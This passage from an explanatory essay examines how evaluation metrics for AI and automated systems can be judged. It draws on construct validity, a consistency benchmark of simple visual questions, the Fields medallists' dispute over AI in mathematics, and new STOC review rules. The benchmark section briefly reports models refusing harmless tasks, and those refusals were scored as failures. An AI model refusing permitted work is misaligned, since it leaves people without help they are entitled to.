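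In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy, so the ruling did not find that UnitedHealth had done anything wrong. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence.

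The surviving claims are mostly about who made the coverage decisions. UnitedHealth wrote in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make them, and the families say that a program did instead. The court can settle that dispute without considering whether a predicted length of stay is a good reason to stop paying for someone's care. If doctors did make the decisions, the families could still ask why they should have given the prediction any weight, but a contract that specifies only who decides would not entitle the families to an answer.

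## By what standard can an evaluation criterion be judged?

Anyone who buys, regulates or challenges an automated system needs a way to tell whether it is good. They usually rely on another measurement, such as how accurate the system is, how many of its decisions people overturn on appeal, or how well it does on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Like an objective, an evaluation criterion of this kind may be precise and easy to check but have little to do with what makes a system good.

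### Checking one metric against another

The obvious way to test a metric is to compare it with a more trusted one. Suppose a company sells the clinic a program that scores patients by need, and the clinic compares the scores with a nurse's count of uncontrolled conditions. The correlation is 0.71, which sounds encouraging.

But the nurse's count is also a metric, and it contains mistakes. If the mistakes vary as much as real need does and are independent of it, need and mistakes each have a correlation of √½, or about 0.71, with the count. A program that measured need perfectly would then match the count no better than one that ignored need and picked up only whatever causes the nurse's mistakes, such as untidy notes, so the comparison can't be used to distinguish them.

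The clinic could check the nurse's count against a doctor's assessment, but it would then need a reason to trust the doctor. Each comparison shows only how two metrics relate. This regress is narrower than the general regress of justification, in which people can keep asking why health or pain matters. Here everyone may agree that need matters but not know whether they have measured it.

### From a score to a claim

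Psychologists have long faced this problem because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call such things constructs. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, and Samuel Messick later made it the centre of a general theory of testing. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to algorithmic systems. They argue that many harms attributed to these systems come from a mismatch between a construct, such as need, and how designers measured it.

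Suppose the clinic judges its program by asking the chosen patients, a year later, how much better they feel on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average answer is 7. The clinic first has to state what it is claiming. "Patients gave an average answer of 7" is hard to dispute. "The program chooses patients who benefit from a place" is a much larger claim, because it assumes that the answers reflect patients' health and that the care programme caused the improvement.

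The clinic then has to define benefit in enough detail to compare the definition with the question it asked. Messick described two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as this one would if patients ignored their pain when answering. It can also measure something irrelevant, such as how grateful they are to the nurse.

The clinic can then look for evidence that links the score to the claim. Some of its questions are factual, and others require value judgements.

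| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Do patients whose health is unchanged give the same answer a week later? | Facts |
| Do patients who report more benefit have fewer emergencies the following year? | Facts |
| Do the answers agree with other signs of benefit, such as how far patients can walk? | Facts, once the clinic has decided what counts as benefit |
| Does benefit include relief for a patient's family? | A judgement of value |
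| How much error is acceptable? | A judgement of value, informed by facts about the harm that errors do |

This evidence can show more than a chain of comparisons can. For instance, the clinic could test whether untidy notes affected the scores from the company's program by retyping a random half of the notes and seeing whether their scores changed. This test wouldn't require a perfect measure of need, because retyping a note doesn't change the patient's health.

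No experiment will settle the questions about value, though. Jacobs and Wallach point out that people disagree about how to define constructs like fairness. Amsterdam, for instance, had to decide for itself which error rate its welfare model should equalise.

Messick argued that validity also depends on the consequences of using a score, and Jacobs and Wallach include consequences in their account too. Suppose the clinic asks its question only in English and takes places away from patients who report little benefit, so that patients who misunderstand the question may lose their places. For Messick, this harm counts against the validity of the score because it comes from a flaw in the test. An insurer that used an accurate measure of illness to raise sick people's premiums would also cause harm, but that wouldn't show that the measure was inaccurate.

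Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid if the thing it is supposed to measure exists and differences in that thing cause differences in the scores. On this view, the consequences of using a test don't determine its validity, just as a thermometer measures temperature whatever people do with the reading. This seems a clearer use of "valid", but it leaves open whether anyone should use the score. Consequences can still be evidence about validity. As Goodhart's law suggests, patients may learn to give whatever answer keeps their places, so that their scores no longer reflect what the test is supposed to measure.

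### Adequate for what?

How much error the clinic can accept depends on what it wants the score for. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* applies this idea to the norms people use to judge machine-learning systems. Some researchers hold that a system must be fair, for example, while many engineers accept any design that doesn't reduce performance. The paper proposes judging these norms by whether they lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose in a particular setting. It takes this standard from the philosopher Wendy Parker, who argues that a model has to suit its users, their methods and the circumstances as well as the thing it represents.

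One of the paper's examples is a tool for academic recruitment that scores the sentiment of CVs. It marks "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. The tool could score sentiment with perfect accuracy and still be a bad way to choose staff.

Judging a metric by its purpose avoids the need for an endless series of further metrics, because a purpose isn't another score. This doesn't show that the purpose is good, and the paper accepts that people sometimes have reason to reject a purpose outright.

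### Right once or right every time

AI models can now solve very hard problems, but they still make mistakes on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three variants that need the same skill. The team used only questions that some model had got wrong during development, and kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original without a calculator or other tools.

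Eighteen models then answered every question six times. The usual score, single-try accuracy, is the share of answers that were right. The team's stricter score estimates how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times.

If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all right is:

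(number of ways to pick 4 from *c*) ÷ (number of ways to pick 4 from 6)

This is 1 when *c* is 6 and 5/15, or a third, when *c* is 5. The team multiplies the results for the four questions. A model that answers three questions correctly every time and gets the fourth wrong once therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family and a consistent accuracy of 33%.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistent accuracy |
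|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try and lower on consistency. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but the two scores can conflict much more sharply. For example, model X might always get the same 90 out of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong, while model Y has a 95% chance of being right on any try at any question.

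| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 90% | 95% |
| Right on all four tries at a question | 90% | 81% |
| Right by majority vote of three tries | 90% | 99% |

Suppose the clinic wants a model to read medicine labels from photographs. If the clinic acts on a single reading of each label, Y will make half as many mistakes as X. If the model has to read the same label four times a day and one mistake would be dangerous, X is the better choice. X is also better if the clinic can find out which labels X misreads and give those to a nurse. But if the clinic can pay for three readings and take the majority answer, Y is much better. So the clinic can't choose between the scores until it knows how it will use the model.

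Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of models' shortfall in consistency came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong. They argue that automated and critical work needs models that succeed every time. This is a good reason to report consistent accuracy for such work, but a clinic would also want to know which kind of error was responsible, because asking again helps only with questions the model sometimes gets right.

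The stricter score also reflects a judgement about refusals, which the team counted as failures because it felt that models should not refuse such harmless tasks. If refusals and other missing answers had counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Counting them as correct would be too generous, but in a pharmacy a refusal is much better than a confident mistake, because it prompts someone to check the label.

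The results show that models fail on questions most people can answer, but they don't show that people are more reliable, as the benchmark's name might suggest. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set, which is less than the best model's single-try accuracy on the whole set. Nobody measured people's consistency, but if their mistakes were independent, they would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time. The 97.8% figure is also not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra is right in everyday use, because the team chose questions that models had got wrong.

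The grading involved a small regress of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which was also taking the test, reviewed those marked wrong and judged that about 3% might be defensible. A third model also diagnosed the mistakes, and agreed with Claude about the cause in 84% of cases. This regress isn't very worrying, because most of the questions have short answers that a person can check against the picture, for example by counting the mugs.

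### Solving problems and understanding them

It is harder to check whether a proof has helped anyone understand mathematics. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026). The medallists object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding.

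The medallists make a value judgement, that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and a factual claim, that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies can now rush to announce solutions before anybody has done this work. If the medallists are right, a measure that was valid when people solved the problems may no longer be valid, even when the proofs are correct.

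They also fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage how mathematicians develop ideas and train students. They offer no measurements of this harm and accept that AI could also speed up real understanding.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by taking differences between cubes:

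1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

For the sequence of cubes, the differences become constant after three steps, and the constant is 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers found a similar pattern for higher powers. The attempt would have scored zero on any benchmark of solved problems, but it made later lessons much easier to understand.

Gowers explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, Gowers included, want to understand mainly so that they can solve problems. For the second group, a solution is not a proxy. But wanting to solve a problem isn't the same as wanting someone else to solve it, just as a climber may not want a helicopter to the summit. An AI company's solution might satisfy neither group.

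Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two further replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, observes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen adds that truths can be useful even if we don't understand why they hold. This seems right for an engineer who only needs to know that a method works, but it doesn't help a student trying to learn how to find new methods.

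The other reply comes from M. Levent Doğan, who agrees that understanding matters most but complains that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise thinks that the field mistook the residue of its work for its product long before AI. These criticisms suggest that mathematicians should change their own criteria as well as criticising the companies', though they don't refute the medallists.

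### How STOC changed its criteria

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The organisers worried about the number and quality of submissions, and about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions.

For STOC 2027, each author may submit at most five papers, which the conference makes public under the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The conference will put "substantial weight" on how clearly a paper explains its ideas, and may reject an opaque paper without a full review. Even with the limit, it received 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

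The most unusual rule requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers still judge mainly the paper and needn't watch the video, but if they do, they may reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk. The video therefore works rather like a constraint, since it can rule a paper out but can't make up for flaws such as a missing proof.

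A good talk is itself a proxy for understanding. A nervous author may understand a proof and explain it badly, while a fluent one may have memorised an AI-written script. The video also doesn't test whether authors can answer questions, which was one of the organisers' main worries. A live interview would test this better but would take far more of the reviewers' time.

Still, the rule suits the conference better than it would suit mathematics as a whole. The organisers say that STOC exists both to select the best papers and to bring researchers together to learn about new work. An author who can't explain a correct theorem may have contributed to knowledge but will be of little use to the audience. The organisers also call the rules experiments, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how well the videos will reveal an author's understanding.

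FOCS, another leading conference in the field, is starting by reconsidering its goals. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers which of the conference's traditional goals, such as selecting the best work, spreading understanding and introducing young researchers, should remain priorities. Reviewers will find it easier to choose criteria if they know which goals the criteria should serve, though the survey answers won't determine how to review papers.

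### Scoring ethical value itself

Evaluators could try to score ethical value directly instead of looking for better proxies. In one proposal, called decisional value scores, evaluators start with an ethical standard and check whether each of a system's decisions meets it. They can then report the score for one decision, the total, the average, or the share of decisions that meet the standard.

The share of decisions that meet a standard and the number that fail it can rank two systems differently. Suppose one system meets the standard in 90 of 100 decisions and another in 950 of 1,000. The second has the better share, 95% against 90%, but it has made 50 bad decisions and the first has made ten. Which measure matters depends on whether the evaluator is choosing a method for future cases or assessing how much harm each system has done.

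The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one decision. Suppose the clinic should have chosen C and D, but its program chose B and D. If choosing a pair is a single decision, the program got it wrong and scores 0%. If accepting or rejecting each patient is a separate decision, the program was right about A and D and wrong about B and C, so it scores 50%. For this reason, the proposal recommends comparing systems only when the evaluator has counted their decisions in the same way.

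One proposed formula combines several values by taking a weighted sum of benefits and wider ideals, such as protecting nature. It lowers the result for unfairness and excludes decisions that violate people's rights. A difference of more than 20% between groups can also exclude a decision. The designers acknowledge that somebody has to choose the weights, the list of rights and the 20% limit.

Even the simpler scores depend on judgement. The designers rated three early language models for transparency, using a scale on which closed training data should score 0 for access. They described the data behind Meta's Llama 2 as closed but gave it 0.75, because Meta had disclosed more about its sources than the other companies. That score doesn't follow from the definition, though it may be a fair assessment of Meta's openness. Another suggested rule counts a decision as transparent if a SHAP or LIME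 explanation is available. A bank could score 100% on this rule without telling anyone why its lending criteria were reasonable.

So decisional value scores run into the same difficulty if people use them to discover which decisions are ethical. They are more useful once people have agreed on a standard, because an evaluator can then judge people and machines by that same standard and find the decisions that fail it. If the clinic's staff agree that the sickest patient should always get a place, they can score the director and the program on how often each chooses that patient. A colleague who thinks that healthy months matter more would need a different score, and the staff would have to argue with that colleague about which patients the clinic should help.
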